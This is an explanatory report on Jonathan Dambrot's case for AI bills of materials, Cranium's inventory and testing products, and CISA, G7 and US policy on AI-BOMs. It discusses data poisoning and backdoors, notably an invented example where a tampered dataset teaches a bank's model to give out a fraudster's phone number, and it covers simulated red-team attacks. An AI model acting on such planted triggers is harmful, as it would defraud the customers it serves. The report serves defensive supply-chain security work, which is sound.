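# Jonathan Dambrot's advocacy for AI bills of materials

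## Dambrot's background and what an AI bill of materials is

Jonathan Dambrot is the chief executive and co-founder of Cranium, which sells software for securing AI systems. He argues that organizations will soon be in trouble if they can't say how they use AI, whether that AI is secure and compliant, and what its supply chain looks like. An AI bill of materials (AI-BOM) is meant to answer these questions by listing, in machine-readable form, the models, datasets and software in an AI system and where they came from.

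Cranium's product literature uses the term "AI bill of materials" (AI-BOM) more than Dambrot does. In a brochure, Cranium (2024) offers to find a customer's AI libraries, models and datasets and create an AI-BOM from them. In *AI Security*, a 2023 conversation with the podcast host Brett, Dambrot himself spoke of visibility, transparency and supply-chain risk.

His career partly explains why his argument gives so much attention to suppliers. He ran Prevalent, a company that assessed the risks its customers took on from their suppliers, and sold it at the end of 2016 to a private equity firm (Insight Venture Partners, according to a National Cryptologic Foundation biography). In 2019 he joined the accounting and consulting firm KPMG, where he became a partner and led its third-party security business. A third party is any outsider whose products or services an organization relies on. His teams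 were building machine learning into their work and running very sensitive data through it, and he told Brett that he couldn't find anybody talking about how to secure it. He pitched Cranium to KPMG and worked on it in the firm's incubator for a couple of years before it became a separate company in March 2023, so the idea dates from about 2021.

In the same interview he called AI a third-party risk in its own right. Some industries employ no data scientists and buy AI as a service, so they depend on suppliers to know what is inside an AI system. A bill of materials is the kind of solution a supplier-risk specialist would propose.

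### The software bill of materials

Manufacturers have long kept bills of materials, which list a product's parts. According to IBM Research's *Toward a transparent supply chain for AI*, software bills of materials appeared in the 2010s, at first to help companies comply with open-source licenses and later, as attacks grew more common, also for security.

Developers build much modern software from components that other people wrote. A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of those components and how they depend on one another. A dependency is a component that another component needs in order to work. Most dependencies have their own dependencies, so the list forms a tree. For example, a company may buy a payroll program without knowing that it includes a reporting tool, which includes a library for reading dates that a volunteer maintains in their spare time.

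The list is useful when someone finds a flaw in one of those buried parts. Courtenay Ngo of Microsoft, writing for the software industry group SAFECode, names Log4j as one of the cases that created the demand for SBOMs. Log4j is a free library that Java programs use to keep logs, and a flaw disclosed in December 2021 let attackers take over machines running it. A huge number of products contained the library, often several layers down. Companies with SBOMs could search them for its name and the affected versions to find those products, while other companies had to scan their machines or write to every supplier and wait for replies.

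CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and its partners, adds that if a component is missing from the list, readers should be able to conclude that a flaw in it doesn't affect them. That is a demanding standard because it requires a complete list. If an SBOM stops at the first layer of the dependency tree, readers will wrongly conclude that some products are unaffected.

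The US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency had been convening industry on SBOMs since 2018, and on May 12, 2021 the White House made them federal policy with Executive Order 14028, on the nation's cybersecurity. The order defined an SBOM as "a formal record containing the details and supply chain relationships of various components" in software, and compared it to the list of ingredients on a food package. It called for guidance on provenance, meaning origin, and on giving purchasers an SBOM for each product. It also gave the Commerce Department 60 days to publish the minimum elements that an SBOM should contain.

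The result was the US Department of Commerce's *The Minimum Elements For a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2021). It set out seven data fields:

- the supplier of the component
- the component's name
- its version
- any other unique identifiers
- its dependency relationship
- the author of the SBOM data
- the time of writing

Most of these fields identify the component so that a program can match it against a database of known vulnerabilities. The baseline list does not include vulnerability data, which has to come from elsewhere. The department wrote that an SBOM "will not solve all software security problems" but would give other tools a foundation to build on. It also warned against reading the minimum elements as new federal requirements.

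### What an AI system adds

An AI system is software, so an ordinary SBOM covers a good part of it, such as the code that displays a chat window or loads a model into memory. But much of its behavior comes from things that are not code. Ngo points out that an SBOM for an AI system may omit training data, pre-trained models, model weights and configurations, and that risks specific to AI can then go unnoticed.

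A model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that it acquires in training and that determine how it responds. An SBOM author could reasonably leave out the file that contains them, since CISA allows an SBOM to exclude files that are not code. An engineer also cannot find a flaw by reading through the weights, as one might by reading a library's source code. But an AI-BOM can identify exactly which file is in use by recording its hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from the file and that changes if anyone alters the contents. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), which brings together the seven governments' cybersecurity agencies, lists a hash of the weights or model file among its suggested entries.

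Developers train a model on one dataset and often fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, more specialized one. Both datasets are vulnerable to data poisoning, where someone tampers with training data so that the resulting model misbehaves.

Datasets also fit awkwardly into the SBOM's idea of a dependency. CISA defines a dependency relationship as one where a component is "necessary for the operation of the other". Read strictly, this excludes training data, because a model runs without it once training is over. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group uses a wider definition that also covers a component largely derived from another. An AI-BOM needs the wider definition because poisoning can spread from a component to those derived from it.

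Many organizations download an open-weight model, meaning one whose developer publishes the weights, and fine-tune it instead of training a model from scratch. A defect in the base model may well survive the fine-tuning, so the list has to name the base model as well as the finished one. Provenance for an AI system therefore means more than the executive order's one-word gloss. It is the record of where a model or dataset came from and how people changed it. For a dataset, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group wants that record to cover the sources, the method of collection (web crawling, say, or a commercial agreement), the cleaning and labeling, and the method of generation if the data are synthetic.

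Hosted services are the hardest part to list. Many AI products send requests to a model on a vendor's computers through an API, an interface that lets one program call another. The customer never has the model file and so cannot hash it, and the vendor may replace the model without the customer noticing. For closed models, Ngo expects that an AI-BOM may contain little beyond the vendor's name, a version and a file hash, which would identify the model but not show what it was built from.

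Other writers call the same record an AIBOM, an AI-SBOM or an "SBOM for AI". The two main open SBOM formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, can now hold the additional entries.

### An invented example: the bank's chatbot

The bank in this example, the components of its chatbot and their version numbers are all invented. The chatbot answers customers' questions. The bank's engineers fine-tuned an open-weight model on two datasets, one of their own and one from the internet. The chatbot also relies on four software libraries and an outside translation API for customers who write in other languages.

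The engineers don't write the AI-BOM in one sitting. Ngo recommends generating it at several points: after preparing the data, during training or fine-tuning, at deployment, and again whenever the model, its data or its dependencies change. For the base model, whose training they never saw, they have to work from whatever its developer published, such as the model card, a short description that accompanies a model. Leaving out hashes, licenses and some other fields that a full record would hold, they end up with this:

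| Component | Version | Supplier | Origin | Depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support chatbot | 3.2 | The bank | Written in-house | Support model, model-serving library, web framework, translation API |
| Support model | 1.4 | The bank | Fine-tuned in-house | Base model, Past Chats, Finance Q&A |
| Base model (open-weight) | 2.0 | Outside AI developer | Public model repository; training data undisclosed | Unknown |
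| Past Chats (dataset) | 7 | The bank | Customer conversations, names removed | None |
| Finance Q&A (dataset) | 5 | Volunteer project | Public dataset repository; text from web forums | Unknown |
| Model-serving library | 0.9 | Open-source project | Public package registry | Numerical library |
| Numerical library | 2.3 | Open-source project | Public package registry | None |
| Web framework | 4.1 | Open-source project | Public package registry | Logging library |
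| Logging library | 1.8 | Open-source project | Public package registry | None |
| Translation API | Undisclosed | Outside vendor | Hosted service | Unknown |

The last column uses "depends on" in the wide sense, so it includes the data and the base model the bank used to make its own model. An ordinary SBOM would cover the four libraries and the chatbot's own code, but it could easily miss both datasets and both models.

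Now suppose the volunteers behind Finance Q&A announce that someone tampered with version 5 by planting examples that teach a model to give out a fraudster's phone number when a customer reports a lost card.

The bank's security team searches all of its AI-BOMs for Finance Q&A, version 5, and compares hashes to confirm that the bank's copy is the poisoned one. The search finds one model, Support model 1.4, so the team next looks for anything that depends on it. They find the chatbot, as expected, and also a second model, listed in the AI-BOM of a different system. The complaints department had fine-tuned Support model 1.4 to sort incoming letters. Nobody in that department had worked with Finance Q&A, and they would not have thought the warning concerned them. The team repeats the search for the letter-sorting model and finds one product that uses it, and nothing further. Two models and two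 products therefore depend on the poisoned dataset, directly or indirectly.

The previous release of the chatbot, 3.1, ran on Support model 1.3, which the engineers had fine-tuned on version 4 of Finance Q&A. If the tampering began with version 5, the bank can restore release 3.1 the same afternoon.

The bank also has a staff search tool that runs on the base model without fine-tuning. That tool's AI-BOM doesn't list Finance Q&A, but the base model's developer never disclosed its training data, which may well have included that public dataset. The bank can ask the developer. Until it gets an answer, it can say only that it has no evidence of a problem with the search tool, which is much weaker than the clearance a complete SBOM gives for a library.

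The repair also differs from a software repair. Installing a corrected version usually fixes a flawed library, but deleting a poisoned dataset doesn't change weights that were already trained on it. The bank has to fine-tune the base model again on clean data, then rebuild the letter-sorting model from the result. The search shows only which models were exposed to the poisoned data, so the team has to test Support model 1.4 to find out whether it gives out the fraudster's number.

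The law firm Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) also argues that a good AI-BOM can help a company find the systems affected by a tainted dataset or compromised model, and that a company without one may struggle to. The firm is reasoning about how such an incident would go, and cites no company that has traced one this way.

The reasoning also holds only if somebody wrote the Finance Q&A row. If an engineer had fine-tuned the model on that dataset without recording it, the security team would run the same search, find no match, and tell the bank that its chatbot was safe.

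## Dambrot's case for an AI inventory and the products Cranium built on it

An AI-BOM can list only what somebody has found, and Dambrot's argument starts from his belief that security teams had found very little. He told Brett that while developing Cranium, he talked to about 100 chief information security officers over a couple of years. He asked how they got visibility into their organizations' machine learning and AI systems, and "couldn't get a positive answer". He didn't blame them, since they had other problems already hurting them.

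By June 2023, Dambrot was saying that ChatGPT had made organizations of all sizes aware that they didn't know where they or their vendors were using AI, or whether it was trustworthy (SiliconANGLE, *Cranium launches AI Card to streamline compliance and trustworthiness*, 2023).

All of this rests on his experience. He didn't tell Brett who the 100 were, how he chose them or how many had a partial answer, and some were presumably people he hoped to sell to. The conversations are also at least three years old, so they are poor evidence of what security teams know now. Still, he had seen the same gap when he worked at KPMG.

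Dambrot told Brett that many people he met didn't know the terms for attacks on AI, such as data poisoning, backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave) and evasion (inputs designed to fool a model). In KPMG's *Innovation leader in delivering trust and security to AI models* (2023), he said ordinary security tools would not be enough because models learn from new inputs, which opens them to attacks that need new defenses.

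He puts discovery first and these threats second. He doesn't explain why, but a team can't test a model it doesn't know about, or check the data that went into it. This is the best-argued part of his case, and it would hold even if half of the 100 security chiefs had given him a good answer. But although security requires a list, a list isn't enough. Even a perfectly accurate AI-BOM can include a poisoned dataset without showing that anything is wrong with it. Dambrot seems to accept this, since he described attack monitoring to Brett as a separate part of the product.

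He then extends the argument to suppliers. If a company that buys all its AI faces the same attacks as one that builds its own, it needs to see inside its suppliers' systems too. "If you don't know where your, or your suppliers' models come from" or how they are behaving, he said in a release by Cranium and Supply Wisdom (2025), "you're exposed". The inference is sound, but it doesn't give suppliers any reason to provide that visibility.

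In August 2025, Dambrot and Kelly Combs, who works on trusted AI at KPMG, discussed whether buyers can trust their AI suppliers. getAbstract's *AI Governance in the Agentic Era* (2025), a summary of their conversation, reports that AI vendors sign pledges to build security in from the start but frequently don't carry them out, so most outside models reach companies without built-in security. The summary gives no count of pledges kept and broken, so this too is testimony from people who work in the field.

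Dambrot's argument ends with a forecast that companies will face trouble if they can't account for their AI to clients, regulators and their own managers. He told Brett to expect it in "months, not years", because he saw regulations coming and thought there was too much trust in AI. Cranium's *Securing the AI Revolution* (2024) offers one anecdote about demand from clients. The security office of a global financial firm was preparing a new service for its top clients, and used Cranium partly to reassure them that the service's AI was secure.

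### From a list of systems to a list of parts

A simple register of AI systems would satisfy much of this argument. A company could keep one in a spreadsheet, with a row each for the support chatbot, the fraud model and the tool that sorts job applications, and could then answer the question Dambrot put to the security chiefs. An AI-BOM also records the datasets and base models inside each system, and only the worries about poisoned data and suppliers' models justify that extra work. Dambrot talks about "visibility" for both the register and the AI-BOM, which makes the AI-BOM look like a smaller step than it is.

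Dambrot came close to asking for an AI-BOM by name in October 2024, when Cranium (2024) announced its discovery tool, Detect AI. He said companies were racing to "discover and document their AI libraries, models and datasets" to understand their risks. These are roughly the items an AI-BOM lists. Cranium used the term in the release's subheading and list of features, but Dambrot didn't use it in his quote.

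In the August 2025 conversation, Dambrot added a reason for listing AI components that has more to do with saving work than with preventing attacks. According to getAbstract, he said that governance frameworks must catalog and monitor these components as reusable assets. The idea is to sort them into types, such as models, agents and the software that coordinates them, and to recognize the same risks wherever a component is reused. If 40 applications use the same model, the risk team can assess it once and reuse most of the result.

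A company can't reuse all of its assessment of a model for every application, because a model that is harmless when it summarizes meeting notes may be dangerous when it can issue refunds. But a company with thousands of AI applications can hardly assess each one from scratch, and without a list of parts it wouldn't know which 40 applications share the model.

Dambrot profits if companies accept the argument, since Cranium sells the inventory. SecurityWeek's *AI Security Firm Cranium Raises $25 Million* put total investment in the company at $32 million. KPMG and the investment firm SYN Ventures took minority stakes when Cranium became independent, so Combs's employer had a financial interest too. These interests are a good reason to want evidence from people who don't stand to profit, but they don't settle whether the argument is right. Someone who sincerely believed it might well start a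 company like Cranium.

He has also made this case outside his own products. He told Brett that Cranium had worked with the Global Resilience Federation, a nonprofit through which industries share threat information, and with KPMG and about 20 other organizations. Together they produced two AI security guides for practitioners.

### How the products work

Cranium's *Full Visibility and Control for Enterprise AI* presents the company's products as a sequence in which a customer discovers its AI, inventories it, tests it, fixes what the tests find, verifies the result and shares it with partners. The products came out in a different order, with the AI Card, which belongs near the end, dating from June 2023 and Detect AI, which belongs at the start, from October 2024. Before Detect AI, Cranium offered some visibility through dashboards that showed customers what data their AI models could reach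 and where that data went, according to VentureBeat's *Cranium raises $25M to fund enterprise AI monitoring, security and compliance platform*.

**Detect AI** searches a company's code repositories, where developers store their code and its history. Cranium says the tool combines AI with deterministic logic, which uses fixed rules that always give the same answer. One such rule could simply flag every file that loads a well-known machine-learning library. According to Cranium, the tool takes only hours to label the repositories that contain AI, and it tracks repository systems' limits on automated requests so that scans don't disrupt developers' work.

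The output is roughly the register of systems described above. Cranium also presents it as a remedy for shadow AI, which is AI used without the security team's knowledge. It can help with shadow AI that developers build, but if an employee pastes customer records into a chatbot on a website, there is nothing in a repository for the tool to find.

**CodeSensor** then uses large language models to read public and private repositories and identify the models, datasets, technologies and infrastructure in an AI system, according to *Cranium Solutions for the Public Sector*, a product listing by Carahsoft, which resells technology to government agencies. It generates the AI-BOM from these components. Cranium says its AI-BOMs also document each system's owner and purpose.

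A language model is a reasonable tool for this job. Developers can refer to a model or dataset in many ways, such as a web address in a settings file or a name that the program assembles as it runs, and fixed rules would miss some of them. But language models make mistakes, so somebody has to check the list.

The tool can also list only what it finds in code. A scan of the invented bank's code could find the name of the base model, because the chatbot has to load it, but not the model's undisclosed training data. So for suppliers' models, the tool can show the buyer that information is missing but can't provide it.

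The next step is the **vulnerability check**. In a case study of a life sciences customer, Cranium says its platform compared each AI-BOM with several outside sources and Cranium's own threat database. One outside source, OSV, is a database of known flaws in open-source software, so a match on a library's name and version is close to a definite finding. Another, MITRE ATLAS, is a catalog of the methods attackers use against AI systems. A match there means that a type of attack might work on this kind of system, and the team still has to find out whether it does.

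Cranium's *Adopt and accelerate AI safety*, a listing in the marketplace of the risk-management software company Archer, describes a product called Arena, which builds a simulation from the customer's AI bill of materials (AI-BOM) and attacks the simulation instead of the live system. A companion product, Shield, supplies guardrails as a settings file and repeats the attacks to see whether they still succeed. The AI-BOM is therefore used for testing as well as record-keeping, but a component missing from the list may also be missing from the simulation and so go untested.

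The **AI Card** packages the results for outsiders. According to the Archer listing, it holds the AI-BOM, a vulnerability report, and attestations, which are the supplier's formal statements that the system complies with the EU AI Act, the risk management framework of the US standards agency NIST, the international standard ISO 42001, or the customer's own policies. SiliconANGLE reported at the launch that a buyer could set different security benchmarks for each vendor, and that the tool could fill in some compliance information from data already on the platform.

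Cranium calls the card a "digital passport". That comparison is too generous, because a government checks who the holder is before issuing a passport, while a company can make an AI Card out of statements about itself. The card's three parts deserve different amounts of trust. A buyer can check parts of the AI-BOM against the product and can ask how the vendor ran the vulnerability tests. An attestation is a promise, so the buyer has to rely on the vendor's word, which is what Dambrot and Combs complained about when they discussed the pledges.

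### Agents and suppliers

An AI agent is a program in which a model chooses its own next steps and uses other software, known as tools, to carry them out. The parts of an ordinary chatbot change when a developer changes them, but agents make an inventory harder to keep because they may call on a tool or another agent that nobody thought of as part of the system. The August 2025 conversation touched on companies with thousands of interconnected agents and no clear way to list them or assess how they combine.

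Two months later Cranium released AgentSensor, which detects the agents in a company's applications, the tools they use and the other agents they interact with, according to Help Net Security's *New Cranium AI features enhance compliance, security, and agentic AI scalability* (2025). In AI-BOM terms, these are new kinds of component and new dependencies between them. Including them is a sensible extension of Dambrot's argument, because an attacker who controls a tool may be able to influence every agent that relies on it.

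But a list of the tools an agent can use doesn't show a security team how the agent has used them. In 2026 Cranium bought Aiceberg, a company that specializes in the risks of agents, and said the deal would bring tools to monitor and control agents. Aiceberg's chief executive, Alex Schlager, became Cranium's chief technology officer. The purchase suggests that Cranium doesn't think an inventory is enough to make agents safe.

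In July 2025, Cranium and Supply Wisdom announced Know Your AI, which extends the AI inventory to suppliers. Supply Wisdom monitors its customers' suppliers for signs of trouble, much as Dambrot's earlier company assessed supplier risk. The product is meant to map where a supplier's models came from, what data they were trained on and where the supplier uses them. It also includes continuous monitoring and test attacks on the AI of both the customer and its suppliers. The companies planned to offer it from the last quarter of 2025, and more widely in early 2026.

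The name comes from "Know Your Customer", the checks banks make on the people and companies they deal with. A bank has to establish who a new customer is, judge how risky the relationship might be, and keep watching the account for unusual activity. The comparison works well for this last duty, because a supplier can replace a model at any time, and a check made only when the contract is signed would miss the change.

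The comparison with banks' customer checks works less well for AI that a company buys from a supplier. The law requires banks to make these checks, and a customer who won't produce identification generally can't open an account. The customer's documents also come from a third party, usually a government. A company that buys AI often has neither that leverage nor independent documents. A large bank may be able to make disclosure a condition of its contract with a small software vendor, but a small company that asks a leading AI developer for a list of its training data will probably be turned down. Know Your AI can organize what suppliers disclose and test how their systems behave, but it can't make them disclose more.

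### Two customers

Cranium has published case studies of two unnamed customers that used these products. *How a leading Global Financial Services organization exposed critical AI vulnerabilities* covers suppliers in more detail. The financial firm wanted to know about the AI in products it bought from 15 vendors, so it asked them for AI-BOMs. The vendors produced the AI-BOMs with CodeSensor, and one user reported setting up the connection and generating a bill of materials in 30 minutes. Each vendor then attested to its own compliance with requirements based on the NIST framework, and this attestation generated an AI Card to share with the firm.

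Cranium reports 54 models, 229 technologies and 57 vulnerabilities across the 15 vendors. The average of 3.6 models per vendor sounds plausible. The AI-BOMs were also supposed to cover datasets, but Cranium gives no figure for them, which matters because poisoned data is one of the main threats in Dambrot's argument.

The 57 vulnerabilities are also hard to interpret. Cranium first says CodeSensor found them, and later says test attacks in Arena revealed 57. The attacks may have confirmed every flaw the scan flagged, or the writer may have used one total twice. This matters because a flaw exploited in a test is much better established than a match in a database. The one example Cranium describes is a sentiment analysis model that was open to inference attacks, in which an attacker typically sends a model many queries to learn about its training data or inner workings. Cranium recommended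 tighter access and a limit on queries, among other measures, but doesn't say whether the vendor adopted them or how many of the 57 flaws were fixed.

The case shows that a big customer can get vendors to produce AI-BOMs, which is useful to know because most buyers have little leverage. It is weaker evidence that companies don't know what AI they run, because Cranium doesn't say how many of the 54 models were new to the financial firm or the vendors. The case also doesn't include the number of models the scans missed. To estimate that, someone would have to run CodeSensor on systems with known contents and count the models it failed to find.

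The life sciences company had about 7,000 software projects of its own and didn't know which ones contained AI. Cranium says finding out by hand would have taken nearly a year, and that Detect AI did it in a few hours. CodeSensor then produced AI-BOMs for the systems found, and the vulnerability check ran on each of them. The team fixed problems and scanned again, and the security leadership received monthly reports. This is the full sequence Cranium sells. The case comes closer than the financial one to supporting Dambrot's first step, because a large company needed help to find its own AI.

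Cranium's headline figure is 70,000 AI repositories "scanned", but in the text it reports that its tool found 70,000 repositories containing AI code. If a project has ten repositories on average, 7,000 projects could hold 70,000 of them, but every one would have to contain AI for the text to be correct. If 70,000 is only the number scanned, Cranium never reports how many contained AI, which is what a discovery tool is meant to find.

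The savings figures also conflict. Cranium claims savings of more than 14,000 hours a year and $1.3 million in the headline, but over 2,000 hours a year in the text. The dollar figure fits the larger total, at about $93 an hour. With 2,000 hours it would come to $650 an hour, a high rate for searching repositories. But 2,000 hours is about what one person works in a year, so it fits the estimate of nearly a year of manual searching. The two totals may cover different tasks, but Cranium doesn't explain them.

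Either way, the saving is relative to people searching by hand. Cranium reports no trial against a rival product or a plain text search for the names of common machine-learning libraries, which an engineer could run over the same repositories with almost no effort.

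## What CISA, the G7 and US federal policy ask for

Dambrot expected regulation to help force companies to account for their AI within "months, not years". Three years later, CISA and its G7 partners have published detailed guidance on AI-BOMs, but it doesn't require anyone to produce one.

Dambrot had mixed views on regulation in 2023. He told Brett that he "absolutely" worried about regulators killing innovation, and that the problem was "lumpy" regulation, meaning rules that differ from place to place. The European Union was bringing in its AI Act, while India, he said, had publicly declined to regulate AI. He feared that US states would write inconsistent AI rules, as they had for privacy. He wasn't sure what would happen, but thought companies would probably build new AI systems in less regulated places.

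He did not name any company that had moved. But if anything, his worry conflicts with his commercial interest, because Cranium's AI Card reports compliance with several frameworks and is therefore more useful to a company facing several sets of rules.

### The Global Resilience Federation guides

Dambrot told Brett that he had talked to state and federal officials, but did not name them. His best-documented link to CISA is the work on two guides that Cranium helped produce with the Global Resilience Federation. He said CISA took part, and one of the guides, KPMG's *Balancing ROI and Risk* (2023), lists Garfield Jones and Christine Lai of CISA as contributors, along with Dambrot and three Cranium colleagues. The other guide is probably KPMG's *The leadership guide to securing AI*, which also came out of a working group that the federation convened.

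Dambrot contributed to *Balancing ROI and Risk*, which has a chapter on the AI-BOM, but KPMG wrote up the group's discussions and doesn't record who said what. The chapter defines an AI-BOM by what went into a model: the training data, the pre-trained models and the vendors behind them. KPMG also reports a consensus among security practitioners that it is hard to identify accurately where their organizations use AI. This is better evidence than Dambrot's memory of 100 conversations because the group included likely buyers of AI security products, such as Chevron and Wells Fargo, although it also included Cranium and KPMG.

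Most of the chapter's advice is organizational, such as setting up a committee to approve uses of AI, asking vendors new questions and updating rules for staff. Elsewhere in the guide, KPMG recommends requiring a bill of materials from suppliers. But the guide doesn't list the fields that such a document should contain, so a company that followed the advice would have had to choose them itself.

### From a CISA blog post to the G7's list

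Lai also co-wrote an early CISA statement on the subject with Spring. *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*, published in August 2023, argued that because AI is software, SBOMs should cover AI models and their dependencies, including data. Lai's work on both documents doesn't show that Dambrot influenced CISA, and the federal effort on SBOMs was already about five years old by then.

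Lai and Spring also differed in emphasis from Dambrot, who had argued that ordinary security tools would not be enough for AI. They agreed that some attacks are unique to AI, but thought these matter mainly when the rest of the system is secure. An attacker who wants to change a model's output can also break into the computer it runs on, using methods attackers already know well. If Lai and Spring are right, the ordinary software in an AI-BOM deserves at least as much attention as the models and datasets.

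A community group working through CISA then studied how people would use AI-BOMs. Livesay (2025), in *Community-led SBOM project identifying AI use cases enters final stages at CISA*, reported that the group was examining six main uses and was weeks from finishing. It planned to post its report on GitHub, and CISA was to publish a version after a review. Friedman and Leiserson (2026), in *Driving AI Transparency*, a policy memo for the nonprofit Institute for Security and Technology, cited the report from GitHub as a community document.

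In June 2025 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group published a shared vision of an "SBOM for AI", with a first outline of its contents. Experts led by Italy and Germany worked out the details between August 2025 and February 2026. CISA and the other G7 cybersecurity agencies published the resulting minimum elements in May 2026, in collaboration with the European Commission.

The document has 50 elements in seven groups, which the working group calls clusters. The table gives one element from each cluster, with a possible entry for the invented bank's chatbot.

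| Cluster | Number of elements | Example element | Possible entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata (about the AI-BOM itself) | 10 | Generation context | Generated from source code, before build |
| System level properties | 9 | System data flow | Some customer messages go to an outside translation API |
| Models | 13 | Model hash value | Hash of Support model 1.4's weights |
| Dataset properties | 10 | Dataset sensitivity | Past Chats contains customers' financial details |
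| Infrastructure | 2 | Infrastructure software | Model-serving library 0.9 |
| Security properties | 4 | Vulnerability referencing | Link to a list of the chatbot's known flaws |
| Key performance indicators | 2 | Operational performance | System uptime |

Some of these entries would include information missing from the bank's simpler table. That table listed the chatbot's dependence on a translation API, and the data flow entry adds that customers' messages leave the bank, which a privacy officer would want to know.

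The list also lacks a version element for datasets, which is surprising because it has one for models. The bank's search depended on knowing that it had used version 5 of Finance Q&A, not version 4. The bank could still tell the two apart, but only if it had recorded the dataset's hash or included the version in the dataset's identifier before the warning came.

The working group considered an element for autonomy, meaning how far a system makes decisions without a person. It recognized that this could help a security team judge how much damage a compromised system might do, particularly with AI agents. It left the element out, noting that jurisdictions may deal with autonomy in other ways, including through safety rules. The omission may have made agreement among seven governments easier, but it leaves security teams without useful information. If a poisoned dataset reaches 20 systems, a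 team would want to start with the ones that can move money without human approval.

The working group calls the list's elements "not mandatory" and open to revision, and it warns that an AI-BOM won't improve security enough by itself. Companies also have to connect it to tools such as vulnerability scanners, which is roughly what Cranium sells.

### How the general SBOM guidance treats AI

On July 29, 2026, CISA and partner agencies from more than a dozen countries updated the minimum elements for SBOMs. These apply to all software, including AI, but the update adds no fields for models or datasets. CISA acknowledges that AI systems may need more, mentions the information that AI engineers put in model cards and data cards, and refers readers to the G7 document. A company that follows only the July guidance could produce a complete SBOM for a chatbot without naming the data it was trained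 on.

Under the update, an SBOM's author should state whether missing information is unknown to them or being withheld, a general rule that matters a lot for AI. The bank correctly wrote "Unknown" beside its base model's dependencies because its engineers had no way to find them out. The base model's developer does know what it trained on, so if it left that out of its own SBOM, it would have to state that it was withholding the information. CISA adds that a buyer may treat an SBOM as incomplete if the author withholds essential data about components. Buyers can use that as an argument with suppliers, but CISA can't make suppliers comply because the guidance creates no new requirements.

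### How binding US policy is

Federal policy on SBOMs has become less demanding since 2021. Allan Friedman, who led the government's SBOM work for years and co-wrote the memo with Leiserson, says the Biden White House clearly intended Executive Order 14028 to make SBOMs compulsory for federal suppliers. In CyberScoop's *The slow rise of SBOMs meets the rapid advance of AI*, he says officials never fully spelled out that requirement, which ended up as part of a form on which suppliers attested to their security practices.

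In January 2026 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies spend and operate, also dropped a software security mandate. An earlier memorandum had required agencies to get a self-attestation from software producers, according to *OMB Rescinds Secure Software Development Mandate in Favor of a Risk-Based Approach* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. OMB's *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026), also known as M-26-05, rescinded that memorandum and criticized its "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes".

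Under M-26-05, agencies still "shall" maintain a complete inventory of their software and hardware, but they "may" choose whether their contracts require suppliers to provide a current SBOM on request. An agency must therefore know which software it runs but doesn't have to ask what is in it. A register of AI systems likewise lists the systems without the components that an AI-BOM would show. The memo doesn't mention AI, though a complete software inventory would presumably include AI systems.

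OMB separately advises agencies that want an SBOM for a cloud service to ask for one that covers the environment where the live service runs. This could help with hosted AI, but an ordinary SBOM may still leave out the model.

Before OMB's decision, people who work on SBOMs were already arguing about whether the Trump administration had dropped the subject. CISA had published a draft of its new minimum elements in August 2025 and a joint statement with foreign agencies in September. Josh Corman, a former CISA employee, told CyberScoop that both documents were left over from commitments to the Biden White House. Tom Pace, chief executive of the software security company NetRise, disagreed, saying that senior people at CISA supported the work and that his company had SBOM contracts with several civilian agencies, including CISA. CISA replied that its efforts had increased, and cited its work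 with the G7 on AI and its review of nearly 100 public comments on the draft.

CISA has since finished both projects it cited, so its reply described its own work fairly accurately. Corman's explanation doesn't easily fit the G7 document, since experts did the detailed work after August 2025. But OMB's January memorandum supports the wider complaint. The government has kept improving its description of a good SBOM but has given suppliers less reason to provide one.

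President Trump's AI executive order of June 2, 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), contains no request for a component inventory, an SBOM or an AI-BOM. The order sets up a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes. It also creates a voluntary framework through which developers can give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order leaves companies to work out whether a flaw reported by the clearinghouse affects them.

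Voluntary standards can become hard to refuse once buyers write them into contracts. In *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026), Arnold & Porter warns developers that standards from the order's voluntary framework may later become conditions for government contracts. Morgan Lewis thinks the G7 list may likewise become a reference point for purchasing and vendor contracts. These are the law firms' forecasts, and only buyers with leverage over their suppliers could insist on such terms.

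Some binding rules cover narrower groups. A US law requires makers of certain medical devices to include an SBOM when they apply for approval, and CyberScoop reports that the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require SBOMs for digital products from December 2027. The EU AI Act comes closer to requiring an AI-BOM. Friedman and Leiserson point out that its technical documentation must describe software components, training datasets and where the data came from, although the act doesn't require an AI-BOM as such. A company selling to Europe may therefore have to collect much of the information anyway. Dambrot worried about this unevenness in 2023.

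### Friedman and Leiserson's proposal

Friedman and Leiserson want governments to require AI-BOMs eventually, but only after industry and government agree on what one should contain. In CyberScoop's *A case for how to shape ‘ingredient lists’ for AI models*, Friedman said the idea came from talks with congressional aides and Pentagon staff. He said suppliers provide no data because nobody asks for it, and nobody asks because suppliers don't provide it.

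They don't think the G7 list settles the matter. They object, among other things, that a list explicitly described as "not mandatory" can hardly serve as a baseline. This objection is weak because the Commerce Department's 2021 list, which they treat as the model, didn't create federal requirements either. A baseline can define what counts as an SBOM without requiring anyone to make one.

Their complaint about vague fields is much better. The G7's "security controls" element, for instance, could include encryption, physical controls, administrative measures or training against adversarial attacks. One supplier might write a paragraph and another might link to a 40-page policy, and no program could compare the two. They also say the G7 agencies built the list without broad participation by the people who would have to use it.

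Their **supply-side** route is to agree on a shorter list, which starts with a full SBOM and adds basic facts about each model and dataset, such as its name, version, supplier, license and a hash or similar fingerprint. Unlike the G7, they include a version or date for datasets. They consider the data's original sources, country of origin and processing history harder to standardize. They concede that developers of the largest commercial models often treat training data as a trade secret, so the facts most relevant to security will often be missing for the most popular models. They would keep those fields and record each gap openly, hoping that this and pressure from customers will change what suppliers disclose.

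The memo includes draft legal language for this route. An official would have 540 days to finalize the minimum elements with a working group from industry, universities and civil society. Within another 180 days, the government would have to change its purchasing rules to require an AI-BOM in contracts for AI systems. If everyone met the deadlines, the requirement would take effect about two years after the law passed.

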